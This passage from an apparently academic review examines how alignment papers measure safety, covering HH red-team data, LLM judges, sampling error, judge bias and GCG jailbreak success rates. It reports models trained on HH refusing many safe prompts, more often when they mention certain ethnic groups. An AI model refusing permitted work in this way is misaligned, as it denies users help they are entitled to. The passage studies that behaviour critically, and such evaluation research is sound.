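| CrowS-Pairs | Social stereotypes | 29% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | Resistance to attack | −31% |
| Jailbreaks refined by a language model | Resistance to attack | −43% |
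| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's view | −67% |
| WMDP, biology | Lack of knowledge useful for weapons | −88% |

Scores on both preference benchmarks correlate with capability about as strongly as scores on ability tests correlate with each other. Jailbreak scores do not, and more capable models were, if anything, slightly easier to attack. Among these models, a better preference score therefore mostly indicates a more capable model and gives no reason to expect more resistance to attack. TruthfulQA scores also correlate highly with capability, which weakens the SimPO paper's suggestion of a safety benefit, since it rested on that test. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and Ren and colleagues advise researchers to repeat the analysis as training techniques change.

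This problem matters less in a typical method paper, where both methods start from the same base model. The correlations come from models of very different sizes, and two versions of one model usually differ much less in ability. Ren and colleagues give an example from calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, also depends on accuracy. Its correlation with accuracy across chat models was 95.5%, so it is misleading for comparing their calibration. But Ren and colleagues accept that it may work well for comparing two calibration techniques on one model.

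Preference scores rose with capability across the 26 chat models, but this pattern can reverse when a single model is trained further. When Feuer and colleagues applied DPO to three fine-tuned models, the models' Arena-Hard scores rose by 5 to 23 points, but their world-knowledge scores fell by 1 to 2 points. Greater knowledge can't explain why judges preferred the models after DPO.

A shared base model doesn't fully remove the problem, because post-training can change a model's abilities, as it did for the SimPO model that lost 18 points in school mathematics. A loss of ability can also look like a gain in safety. WMDP, one of the twelve tests in the safety score of Feuer and colleagues, counts wrong answers to questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security as safe, so a method that damages a model's memory can improve the result. Ren and colleagues also doubt that a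 rule to hold the model constant will last, since researchers have tended to drop such rules in later work. They prefer tests designed to separate safety from ability.

### Telling the judge to weigh safety

Supporters of preference evaluation can reply that Feuer and colleagues gave their judge five criteria without saying which mattered most, and so left the weighting to the judge. Researchers worried about harm could instruct a judge to put safety first, as Chen and colleagues did with GPT-5.1.

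Some evidence supports this reply. When Feuer and colleagues varied the parts of the Arena-Hard procedure, the judge's instructions and the choice of baseline affected the rankings most, while even replacing the questions had little effect. Instructions can therefore change the outcome a good deal. In the SafeDPO experiments, however, GPT-4 marked down harmful answers even when the researchers asked it only about helpfulness. The SafeDPO prompts often invited harm and Arena-Hard's rarely do, which may explain much of the difference between the two results.

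Janiak and colleagues provide the most direct support. They told their judge, Llama-3.1-70B, to rate each criterion independently against a reference answer. Expert annotators then rated a sample of 1,920 question–response pairs, covering all five qualities, in the same way. The judge and the annotators agreed on 98.4% of the safety ratings. This is impressive, but the figure is not corrected for chance. If the judge and the annotators each called 95% of responses equivalent to the reference answer, they would agree about 90% of the time by chance.

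Separate ratings also seem to help with judging accuracy. In *Style Over Substance: Evaluation Biases for Large Language Models*, Wu and Aji (2025) had judges rate each quality of an answer separately instead of giving one overall rating. This significantly improved the judgments of language models, especially about factual accuracy, but not those of crowd workers.

Some newer judges still favor style. *LLM-as-a-Judge Fails to Evaluate Multi-Party Social Dialogue* (2026) tested judges including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Flash on conversations among several people. They responded mainly to style, and their agreement with human judges was close to chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.11 to 0.17. Researchers therefore can't assume that a newer judge is free of the problem. But group conversation is a difficult and unusual task, so the result doesn't show that these models would misjudge a request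 for help with fraud.

The evidence for the reply mostly concerns judges that rate safety separately. Authors who report that rating have in effect accepted the case for a separate safety score, since they no longer rely on a preference score alone. If they instead combine safety with other qualities in one overall verdict, the win rate again depends on the mix of prompts. For a question about spreadsheets, both answers are safe, so a judge told to put safety first still has to choose between them on other grounds.

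## What mixed helpful and harmless data can show

Many method papers take their mix of prompts from Anthropic's HH dataset, training on most of it and testing on the rest. How Anthropic collected the data determines what the test can show about safety.

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, paid online crowdworkers to chat with language models. At each turn the worker picked one of two responses, and the conversation continued from there. The team collected the helpful and harmless parts of the dataset separately. For the helpful part, workers asked for help or advice and picked the more helpful and honest response. For the harmless part, they tried to get the model to produce harmful responses, for instance by asking it to help plan a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful one. This kind of testing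 is called red-teaming. Training then treats the less harmful response as preferred.

The team deliberately let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. It selected workers by how well they wrote, without checking their choices. When Anthropic researchers later judged about 320 of the same pairs, they agreed with the workers about 63% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Bai and colleagues call this agreement poor, though they suspect the sample was unusually difficult.

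Because each conversation continued from the more harmful response, conversations in the harmless part of the data tend to get worse as they go on. This helped Bai and colleagues explore how badly a model could behave, but they concluded that it made the data less suitable for teaching good behaviour. A model can score well on a harmful request by just saying "I can't answer that", and it has little chance to learn anything better from the data after the first turn, such as explaining why the request is harmful and talking the user out of it. Some of the team's early models recommended therapy to anyone who expressed any displeasure. The team advises others to have workers pick the best response instead.

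The two parts also differ greatly in size, because the team collected the data in three rounds.

| Source of the responses | Helpful comparisons | Harmless comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| An early model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| The same model, with the best of several responses selected automatically | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Models trained with RLHF and updated about once a week | 22,000 | 0 |

About 73% of the comparisons in HH are therefore about helpfulness. This share reflects the team's priorities in the later rounds, not how often real users make harmful requests. A paper that reports one average over HH still gives harmful requests a weight of about 27%.

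### Opposite lessons in one dataset

For a harmful request, the more helpful response is often the more harmful one, so the helpful and harmless parts of HH can favor opposite responses. Bai and colleagues measured this by training preference models, their name for reward models, on 42,000 comparisons each. They varied the share of helpful comparisons from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points.

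A preference model trained only on the helpful data or only on the harmless data did much worse than chance on the other kind. Random guesses would match the workers' choices half the time, so these models had learned a rule that picked the response the workers rejected more often than not. For example, a model trained only on helpful data would tend to favour the response that gave the bank robber more help.

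Bai and colleagues argue that a preference model trained on a mix of helpful and harmless data can learn both. They suggest that the model may first identify the kind of request and then score the response accordingly. Larger models handled the mixture better. When harmless comparisons were given ten times as much weight, accuracy on helpful ones fell by 7.4% for a model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% for one with 52 billion. Assistants trained on both kinds of data were also very helpful, and much less harmful than those trained only on helpful data.

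This is good evidence that one model can learn both sets of labels, but accuracy here means agreement with the workers, so it doesn't show that the responses they preferred were good. The evidence also depends on measuring the two qualities separately, as Bai and colleagues did, so a method paper that reports a single win rate for all of HH can't show that its model learned both.

### What counted as the harmless response

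Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, examined the preferred responses in the harmless part. They read 400 conversations to develop categories, then labelled a random sample of 4,200, a tenth of that part. They looked only at how the preferred response dealt with the request, and didn't question the workers' ideas of what was harmful.

| Label | What the preferred response does | Share |
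|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | Declines for safety reasons, or explains the harm and offers advice | 11.8% |
| Unhelpful | Fails to answer, for example by writing nonsense, repeating the question or misunderstanding it | 44.5% |
| Harmful | Answers the harmful request or expresses harmful opinions about a minority group | 43.7% |

By these labels, only about one in eight preferred responses is a good example of how to handle a harmful request. In the harmful category, workers had to choose between two bad responses. In one conversation, a user posing as a detective wants to pin a murder on a homeless man who has no alibi. The preferred response asks whether the detective has any homeless friends he could choose from instead. The rejected one suggests accusing the man of an earlier killing as well.

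The requests also vary widely in seriousness. Some workers asked about violent crimes, while others asked what they could write with alphabet soup or whether time only flows forward. HH has no severity labels, so an average over its prompts gives all these requests equal weight.

The exact shares depend on the judgement of the researchers, who did the labelling themselves and labelled most conversations only once. When they labelled 400 items a second time, the totals for each category were similar, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.50. With those totals, a kappa of 0.50 means the two labels matched for about 70% of the items. In one disputed case, the assistant says it wishes the Black Lives Matter movement were less confrontational, which one annotator called harmful and another acceptable. The three categories also have no obvious place for a normal answer to a harmless question, so some good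 answers may have been labelled harmful. Even so, most of the preferred responses could be acceptable only if labelling errors were very common and mostly in one direction.

Other datasets can have the same problem. Chehbouni and colleagues report that BeaverTails' own annotators labeled 45% of its preferred responses as harmful. But BeaverTails has separate safety labels, so developers can find and remove these responses.

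### What models learn from HH

To see how the data affects behaviour, Chehbouni and colleagues trained GPT-2 large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B. They fine-tuned each model on the preferred responses and then applied DPO, using the same settings as the original DPO experiments. They trained one version of each model on the helpful part alone and another on all of HH. For a third version, they removed every conversation whose prompt contained any of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young".

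They then tested each model on the safe and unsafe prompts of XSTest, with 25 responses per prompt.

| Model | Training data | Refusals of safe prompts | Refusals of unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | Helpful part | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| GPT-2 large | All of HH | 33.7% | 61.2% |
| GPT-2 large | HH without identity terms | 23.2% | 49.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Helpful part | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| Pythia 2.8B | All of HH | 16.0% | 44.2% |
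| Pythia 2.8B | HH without identity terms | 17.2% | 39.3% |
| OPT 2.7B | Helpful part | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| OPT 2.7B | All of HH | 26.0% | 62.5% |
| OPT 2.7B | HH without identity terms | 21.4% | 59.3% |

Without the harmless data, the models refused almost nothing. Adding it led them to refuse roughly half of the unsafe prompts, but also between a sixth and a third of the safe ones.

Many of these refusals may be expressions of confusion. Chehbouni and colleagues detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", which models also use when they don't understand a question. When asked how to terminate a contract, the Pythia model trained on all of HH said it was sorry, it didn't understand and it would like the user to rephrase the question. The version trained only on helpful data answered normally. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of the responses from GPT-2 trained on all of HH,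 compared with 0.1% for the version trained only on the helpful part. The researchers think the models probably learned this from the many preferred responses in which the assistant fails to understand.

A response that claims not to understand the question is harmless, so a judge who only has to pick the less harmful response would often prefer it to a harmful answer. But a model that gives this response to a question about atomic bombs hasn't necessarily learned that helping to build one is wrong, since it may give the same response to a question about employment law.

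Search phrases can also miss refusals with unusual wording, and a response without any of the phrases isn't necessarily harmful, so the figures don't measure how often the models respond harmfully. A separate toxicity test gives better evidence that HH can reduce one kind of harm. Chehbouni and colleagues had the models continue each toxic text 25 times and used a classifier to check the continuations for toxicity. For GPT-2, the chance of at least one toxic continuation was 54% after training on the helpful part and 16% after training on all of HH. It also fell for the other two models, from 65% to 44% and from 60% to 49%.

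The models also refused safe prompts more often for some groups of people than for others. The researchers inserted each of the 50 identity terms into 25 safe prompts about discrimination. GPT-2 trained on all of HH refused 92% of these prompts when they mentioned African Americans and 88% when they mentioned Hispanic people, but 30% for "young" and 20% for "older". Terms such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" are more common in the harmless part of HH, while "old" and "young" are more common in the helpful part. The models may therefore have learned to treat mentions of some groups as a sign of a harmful request.

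The versions trained without identity terms provide some support for this explanation. Filtering out the terms removed only about 4% of the training data, but it reduced refusals of safe prompts for almost all of them. On XSTest as a whole, GPT-2 refused fewer safe prompts after filtering, but also fewer unsafe ones. Pythia refused slightly more safe prompts. Chehbouni and colleagues present the filter as a way to test the explanation and do not recommend it as a fix.

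The models in these experiments are small and old. The researchers chose them because they had not been extensively trained for safety, which made it easier to attribute any changes to HH. Larger models may learn better distinctions, as the results of Bai and colleagues suggest, and developers today usually combine HH with other data. The refusal rates are therefore a warning about what HH can teach a model, but a poor estimate of how a modern assistant would behave.

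### How papers use the dataset

Chehbouni and colleagues also surveyed 100 papers that cite the HH paper, chosen by Google Scholar's relevance ranking. They excluded four, mostly because they couldn't access them or the papers barely mentioned the work. Fewer than half of the surveyed papers were about safety. By their classification, 16 used the dataset, eight for safety work and eight as an optimization benchmark without considering safety. These numbers are small, and the ranking favours well-cited papers, so the even split may not hold for method papers in general.

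Half of the papers mention a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, usually as an unavoidable result of making models safer. Chehbouni and colleagues object that some of this trade-off comes from poor data and oversimplified objectives. This is a good point about over-refusal, since refusing a harmless question about an ethnic group doesn't make a model safer. The two goals do conflict when someone asks for help robbing a bank.

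A paper can also train on both parts of HH but test only helpfulness or only harmlessness. The DPO dialogue test used training data from both parts, but the researchers asked GPT-4 "which response is more helpful?" for every test prompt. When a request is harmful, the training labels mark the less harmful response as better, but GPT-4 could take the question literally and choose the response that gives more assistance. A model that had learned its training labels perfectly could therefore lose the comparison.

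It is hard to know whether this happened. In the SafeDPO experiments, GPT-4 often rated harmful answers as unhelpful, so it may have favoured safe responses in the DPO test too. The baseline makes the result even harder to interpret, because the DPO model was compared with the responses that workers had preferred. If the labels of Chehbouni and colleagues are roughly right, many of the preferred responses in the harmless part of the data are confused or harmful. A model could beat a confused response by refusing politely or by giving clear instructions for a crime, and both would raise the win rate equally.

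*Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) introduced REFUEL, a method for training models on whole conversations instead of single replies. In one experiment, the researchers had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model reply to users' messages from HH and trained it with scores from a reward model. They adapted the DPO question to ask GPT-4 "which dialogue is more helpful?" On 500 test dialogues, REFUEL beat the original Llama model in 82.8% of comparisons, and the best rival method beat it in 80.2%.

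In one of their sample judgments, a user asks for pranks to play on a "nerd" at school, and the assistant refuses in both dialogues. GPT-4 prefers the one that also suggests kinder ways to get to know the classmate. This choice is sensible, and the preferred assistant comes closer to the behaviour Bai and colleagues wanted. But neither assistant gave a harmful prank, so the win doesn't show any reduction in harmful answers. Gao and colleagues present their results as evidence of better conversation and don't claim that REFUEL makes models safer, though a reader who sees "Helpful and Harmless" above the win rate could easily assume that it does.

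### How one score can hide a loss

Even if the judge answers the right question for each part, combining the results can hide a decline in safety. With the proportions of HH, the overall win rate is

$$W = 0.73\,W_{\text{helpful}} + 0.27\,W_{\text{harmless}}$$

where $W_{\text{helpful}}$ is the win rate on helpful prompts and $W_{\text{harmless}}$ is the win rate on red-team prompts, for which the judge picks the less harmful response. The following illustration uses invented results for two models, each compared with the same older model.

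| Invented model | Helpful prompts | Red-team prompts | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 35% | 53% |
| B | 45% | 75% | 53% |

Model A loses to the older model on nearly two-thirds of the red-team prompts, but a paper that gave only the overall win rate would report an improvement. With this mix of prompts, a one-point gain on helpful prompts offsets a 2.7-point loss on red-team prompts, so Model A's overall win rate would stay above 50% as long as it won at least 23% of the red-team comparisons. Model B has the opposite strengths and the same overall score.

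A paper can easily avoid this problem by reporting a separate win rate for each part of the data, as the GRAO and LSC-DPO papers do. But a win rate on red-team prompts still only compares one model with another. Suppose two models both answer 80 of 100 harmful requests harmfully, but one usually leaves out a few details. That model might win 70% of the comparisons, although its harmful-response rate is still 80%. The judge often has to choose between two harmful responses, like the worker who compared two ways of framing a homeless man.

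*Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO* (Pant, 2025), a small study, shows how a combined score can hide a decline. Pant compared the base version of OPT-350M, a model with 350 million parameters, with versions trained on HH by supervised fine-tuning, by DPO, and by both in sequence. The test used 50 prompts from the helpful part of HH and 50 from the harmless part. Every prompt from the harmless part contained "kill", "murder" or "rape".

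A single reward model scored every response. Pant counted a response to a prompt from the harmless part of the data as harmless if it scored −3 or more, and a response to a prompt from the helpful part as helpful if it scored above −2. He chose these thresholds after looking at sample responses. The combined score is the average of the harmless rate and the helpful rate.

| Training | Harmless | Helpful | Combined |
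|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 22% | 32% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 48% | 56% | 52% |
| DPO | 36% | 46% | 41% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then DPO | 44% | 66% | 55% |

With DPO alone, the share of harmless responses fell by six points, but the combined score rose by nine because the model became much more helpful. This happened even though the combined score gives helpfulness and harmlessness equal weight, which an average over all of HH does not. The abstract also states that fine-tuning followed by DPO was best on every metric, but fine-tuning alone had the highest harmlessness rate. Readers can find both problems because Pant reports the rates separately.

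The harmlessness rate is questionable, however. The reward model was trained on several sets of human preferences, including HH, so it may have picked up some of the workers' odd choices. It also gives a single score for general quality, and the "harmless" and "helpful" measures differ only in their prompts and threshold. Pant notes that empty and irrelevant responses from the base model got very low scores. The test could therefore count a blank reply to a question about murder as harmful, making the base model look less safe than it was. DPO's apparent loss of six points is a difference of three responses out of 50.

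## Whether reported safety differences exceed the noise

Many papers report safety differences that are small for the size of their tests. Pant, for example, measured a small loss of harmlessness under DPO that a different set of 50 prompts could easily have reversed. The judge, the settings and the quality of the model's writing can also shift the scores.

### Sampling error in tests of a few hundred prompts

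A list of harmful requests is a sample of those people might make. If a model answers 75 of 150 requests harmfully, its measured rate is 50%, but Beyer and colleagues calculate a 95% confidence interval of 41.7% to 58.3%. A model with a true rate of 45% and one with a true rate of 55% could both easily get this score. The interval accounts only for chance in the choice of requests. Randomness in the model's answers and differences between the test and real use add more uncertainty.

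Common safety datasets contain only 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and researchers often use part of one to save computation or focus on hard cases. Beyer and colleagues cite papers that used 40, 50, 100 and 159 prompts. They also note that papers rarely report any measure of uncertainty.

Suppose that a new method really lowers the harmful-response rate from 20% to 15%. The usual formula for the number of prompts that each model must answer is

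$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the true rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the models are equally safe. The 0.84 gives the test a power of 80%, which means an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For rates of 20% and 15%, the answer is about 900 prompts per model.

With 300 prompts per model, the chance of detecting the true five-point improvement is only about 36%, and with 100 it is about 15%. A small test that finds no significant loss of safety is therefore weak evidence that there was none. Small tests also exaggerate the differences they do detect. With 100 prompts, the measured difference has to be more than about ten points to be significant, so the five-point improvement reaches significance only if chance makes it look at least twice as large.

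A perfect score leaves uncertainty too. If a model answers a share $p$ of requests harmfully, the chance of seeing no harmful answers to $n$ requests is $(1-p)^n$. For 300 requests, this chance is 5% when $p$ is about 1%. Zero failures in 300 prompts are consistent with a true rate of nearly 1%, or up to 10,000 harmful answers per million similar requests. SafeDPO's perfect score on the 200 harmful prompts of XSTest is consistent with a rate of about 1.5%.

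Even a leading laboratory's public results can be inconclusive. In a 2024 paper on deliberative alignment, which trains models to reason about written safety rules before they answer, OpenAI reported that its o1 model gave fewer harmful answers than existing models and also refused fewer harmless requests. Beyer and colleagues re-examined the comparison with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, estimating the scores by counting pixels in a chart. One benchmark in the comparison, StrongREJECT, contains 313 harmful requests.

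| Test | o1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless XSTest prompts answered | 232 of 250 | 222 of 250 | 0.12 |
| StrongREJECT requests handled safely, automated judge | 274 of 313 | 247 of 313 | 0.004 |
| StrongREJECT requests handled safely, human judges | 92% | 90% | 0.38 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the models were equal, and researchers usually require it to be below 0.05. The XSTest result misses that threshold, so results on the two public datasets can't establish that o1 was better in both ways. Beyer and colleagues stress that the paper's findings remain sound because OpenAI also used larger internal datasets. Most academic papers test only on the public ones.

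Comparing more models makes it more likely that some difference will look significant by chance. *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for this kind of statistics, re-analysed a public comparison of several models and found that a third of the gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

Some papers on new methods do a good job of showing whether their safety differences exceed the noise. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026), which is about defending models in long conversations, gives a 95% interval for every safety result. Nearly all of these results are based on 500 to 1,400 dialogues. For one model, the new method's interval doesn't overlap the strongest baseline's on any of five tests. *ShallowDefend* also warns that the evidence is much clearer for some of its safety conclusions than for others.

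### Comparing two models prompt by prompt

The calculation of 900 prompts assumes that the two models' results are independent. But both models usually answer the same prompts, and some prompts are harder for both. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) therefore recommends analysing the difference between the models on each question instead of comparing their averages. A prompt that both models fail doesn't help distinguish them, and a paired analysis removes the noise that such prompts add.

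The approximate number of prompts is then

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[q - (p_1 - p_2)^2\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

where $q$ is the share of prompts on which exactly one of the models answers harmfully. Suppose the new method fixes 7% of the prompts and causes new failures on 2%. The harmful-response rate still falls from 20% to 15%, but $q$ is only 9%, so about 275 prompts are enough. If the two models' failures were unrelated, $q$ would be 29% and the formula would again give about 900. Method papers often compare two versions of one base model, which probably share many of their failures, so they have a lot to gain from pairing.

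Beyer and colleagues did not compare o1 and Claude with a paired test, and the published totals don't allow one. On XSTest, o1 failed on 18 harmless prompts and Claude on 28. If all 18 were among Claude's 28, the models differed on only ten prompts, always in o1's favour, and the p-value would be about 0.002. If the two sets of failures didn't overlap, the models differed on 46 prompts and the p-value would be about 0.14. The XSTest result may therefore be stronger than it looks, but only per-prompt results could show this.

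Pairing doesn't correct every error in a paper's statistics. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that the standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. Correct confidence intervals would then be about 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide as the published ones.

### What one answer per prompt hides

A chatbot normally chooses each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so its answers to the same question vary. Most research on robustness instead uses greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable token. This makes results easy to reproduce, but it tests only one of the many answers that users could receive.

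If a request has a 1% chance of getting a harmful answer on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 100 attempts is about 63% ($1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$). Greedy decoding would probably give a safe answer, and repeating it would give the same one. In a test of 300 such requests, greedy decoding might produce no harmful answers, while sampling one answer per request would produce about three. Sampling 100 answers per request would produce at least one harmful answer for about 190 of the requests.

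Sampling several answers per question also makes comparisons more precise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes noise due to the choice of questions from noise due to variation in the model's answers, and finds that the second is usually larger. By averaging over enough answers per question, researchers can detect differences several times smaller with the same questions. Averaging doesn't help with greedy decoding, because every repeat gives the same answer.

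However, repeated sampling gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe answers, independently each time, it will flag at least one of 100 safe answers 63% of the time. A perfectly safe model sampled 100 times per request would therefore appear to fail on most requests. Beyer and colleagues warn that these false positives can make attacks with many attempts look stronger than they are, so someone needs to read the flagged answers.

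### Disagreement between judges

Larger tests don't help if the judge's error differs between the two models. In the comparison of o1 with Claude, the automated judge rated Claude 11.1 points less safe than people did, but o1 only 4.5 points less safe. The unequal error accounted for most of o1's apparent lead, which shrank from almost nine points to two with human judgments.

To see how common such bias is, Beyer and colleagues ran ten attack methods on 25 models, using 300 requests from HarmBench. They scored all 5,269,564 responses with two widely used safety classifiers, one from HarmBench and one from StrongREJECT. The StrongREJECT classifier defines a successful attack more strictly, so it gave lower success rates.

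The difference between the classifiers varied, with biases of up to 24% across models and 25% for particular attacks. A constant difference would matter little, because it would affect every model equally. But the difference clearly varied even among four versions of Mistral 7B derived from one base model. This is worrying for method papers, because a new training method can change a model's style enough that a classifier judges its responses less accurately. Beyer and colleagues had no human labels for these responses, so they can't say which classifier was more accurate.

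*When Scanners Lie* (2026) reports that a judge's uncertainty depends mainly on the type of attack and hardly at all on the model. But it calculates each margin of error from the judge's accuracy on the relevant type of attack, so the margin can't show whether the judge is harsher on some models than others. The result therefore doesn't contradict the bias that Beyer and colleagues found.

*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows which conclusions can hold when the judge changes. Its method, MSD, is meant to make models as safe in languages such as Swahili as they are in English. MSD gives one copy of a model a harmful request in both English and another language, such as Bengali, and tells it to reason in English. It then trains a second copy, which sees only the Bengali, to respond the same way. The off-policy version trains on responses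 written by the first copy, and the on-policy version on responses written by the second. The training data contained no Swahili, so the Swahili results show how well the safety training carries over to a new language.

The evaluation covered 14 versions of each model, including the original, on 500 requests from PKU-SafeRLHF in ten languages. GPT-4o judged the responses first, and GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 later rescored them. The table shows the percentage of responses each judge counted as failures for selected methods. SDRRL trains a model on translations of its own English answers, and rDPO is a variant of DPO designed for unreliable labels.

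| Model | Training | GPT-4o | GPT-5.5 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | None | 22.1 | 17.2 | 19.6 |
| Qwen-3-8B | SDRRL | 9.1 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Qwen-3-8B | MSD, off-policy | 6.5 | 4.8 | 3.9 |
| Qwen-3-8B | MSD, on-policy | 7.6 | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | None | 15.8 | 12.2 | 15.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | rDPO | 6.4 | 1.4 | 3.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | MSD, off-policy | 1.2 | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | MSD, on-policy | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.2 |

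MSD greatly reduced failures under all three judges, so the main conclusion holds. The order of the best methods is less certain. On Qwen, the off-policy version of MSD did better under GPT-4o, and the on-policy version did better under GPT-5.5. Both versions were well ahead of every rival under GPT-4o, but under GPT-5.5 SDRRL beat one version on Qwen and rDPO beat one version on Llama. One caption in the paper describes the rankings as consistent across judges, but the appendix's description of them as not identical is more accurate.

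The reversal on Qwen also shows that a confidence interval for sampling error isn't enough, because the result depends on the judge too. Each figure in the table comes from 5,000 responses. If those were independent, the one-point gap between the two versions of MSD under GPT-4o's scoring would just reach significance, with a p-value of about 0.04. But GPT-5.5 scored the same responses and reversed the order. More prompts would only have made the estimate of the gap under GPT-4o's scoring more precise.

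In a wider check of 280,000 responses from four models, the three judges split two to one on 13% of the responses they had all scored. Qin and colleagues also had five people check a sample of MSD's responses, and these annotators agreed with GPT-4o more than 97% of the time. But they read English translations, so they could have missed problems in the original languages.

Scores from different papers are even harder to compare, because the same name can refer to different measurements. Solanke (2026) catalogued 195 safety benchmarks in *AISafetyBenchExplorer* and found several meanings for attack success rate and closely related scores. Some benchmarks count every successful jailbreak, some count only distinct strategies, and others grade the severity of the response or measure how much a defence reduces vulnerability. An attack success rate of 10% in one paper may therefore be no better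 than 20% in another.

### Unequal settings and tuning

Small technical choices can also change a score. Beyer and colleagues repeatedly attacked the same Llama model with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an automated attack that searches for a string of text to add to a harmful request. They varied details such as the model's numerical precision and the template that marks where each message begins. Across five reasonable setups, the attack success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. Without the system message, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, the rate fell to 47%.

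Each of these rates comes from only 100 prompts, so the smaller differences, such as 73% against 77%, could be chance. The fall to 47% is far too large to be chance. If a paper copied a rival method's score from an earlier publication, such a difference in setup could easily look like an effect of the paper's own method.

Training settings can affect results more than the choice of method. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained DPO and seven variants in the same two stages and searched at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates for each. On Reddit summaries, seven of the eight methods then had win rates between 90.2% and 92.6%. With 500 test posts, the differences among those seven could be due to chance. The eighth method, ASFT, reached 87.2%. Tuning $\beta$ had raised its win rate by 43 points, so a comparison that left $\beta$ at its default value would have made ASFT look terrible.

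After tuning, the four methods that train on the gap between two responses still beat the four that raise or lower each response separately on harder tests with an 8-billion-parameter model. On Arena-Hard, the first group scored between 19.0% and 21.5% and the second between 13.5% and 17.3%. Eight methods can be divided into two groups of four in 70 ways, so chance alone would put the first group entirely above the second about 1.4% of the time. But most of the methods did no better than DPO, which undermines many claims of superiority. The experiments measured win rates and mathematics, so safety scores could differ more.

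Cherednichenko and Klypa tuned Suan but not DPO, IPO or SafeDPO, the methods they compared it with. For those three, they kept the default settings from the papers that introduced them, although those papers used other models and training setups. For Suan, they tried five values of $\tau$ on a Llama model and picked the one that did best on AlpacaEval, MaliciousInstruct and XSTest, all of which also appear in the main results.

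This reuse of the tests probably didn't help Suan much. Across the five values of $\tau$, the harmful-response rate ranged only from 9.8% to 12.3%, and over-refusal on XSTest from 7.0% to 9.1%. Suan's average over-refusal was 18 points below DPO's on XSTest and 28 points below it on OR-Bench, so the choice of $\tau$ can explain very little of these gaps.

The lack of tuning for the competing methods is a more serious concern. Cherednichenko and Klypa partly address it by varying $\beta$ for DPO, SafeDPO and Suan on the Llama model. Suan refused fewer harmless requests and gave more helpful answers at every value they tried. That makes its advantage more believable, but they checked only one of the eight models and did not vary SafeDPO's safety margin in this experiment.

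Qin and colleagues made a fairer comparison by searching the same learning rates and batch sizes for all the main methods that involve training. But the search they describe doesn't include $\beta$, and Gorbatovski and colleagues' results show how much that setting can matter. Tuning all methods equally is fairer than tuning only the new one, but it can still miss the setting that matters most for a competing method.

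### Broken models that look safe

A bad setting can destroy a model's ability to answer, as well as make a method look weak. When Cherednichenko and Klypa lowered DPO's $\beta$ to 0.01, answer quality collapsed. In the DPO loss, $\beta$ multiplies the logarithm of how much training has raised the preferred response's probability relative to the other's. To bring the loss for a pair down to 0.31, training must raise that relative probability by a factor of $e^{10}$ when $\beta$ is 0.1, but $e^{100}$ when it is 0.01. Training with a low $\beta$ therefore tends to push the model very far from its reference.

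Cherednichenko and Klypa call DPO's attack success rate at this setting "uninformative" about safety. Most harm scores rest on the assumption that the model understood the request and then either helped or declined. If it produces nonsense instead, a judge may mark the response safe because it contains no usable instructions. A low rate then shows that the model can't usefully answer any request, harmful or not.

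In one of the main results, the Gemma model trained with SafeDPO gave harmful answers to only 1% to 3% of harmful requests, depending on the prompt set. But its answers on Arena-Hard scored 1.55 out of 5, almost the same as the base model before any post-training. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 64% to 33%, and guessing would give about 25%. The harm scores don't show how much of this apparent safety comes from caution rather than incompetence.

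The base models show the same effect without any safety training. They answered an average of 30% of MaliciousInstruct requests harmfully, and 46% after supervised fine-tuning on ordinary instructions. Fine-tuning taught the models to answer questions, including harmful ones. The base models' rate was lower mostly because their answers were poor, averaging 2.1 out of 5 on Arena-Hard, compared with 3.7 after fine-tuning.

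Over-refusal scores don't reliably reveal a broken model, because incoherent responses don't count as refusals. Qin and colleagues count invalid responses as failures so that incoherence isn't rewarded, but this can make a model look dangerous when it is only incoherent. On MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful requests in ten languages, Qwen-3-8B with off-policy MSD had an attack success rate of 63.8% in Swahili, made up of 6.7% unsafe responses and 57.1% invalid ones. A paper that counted invalid responses as safe could have reported 6.7% for the same model. Readers can see this difference only because Qin and colleagues report the two figures separately.

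### When small or flawed tests are enough

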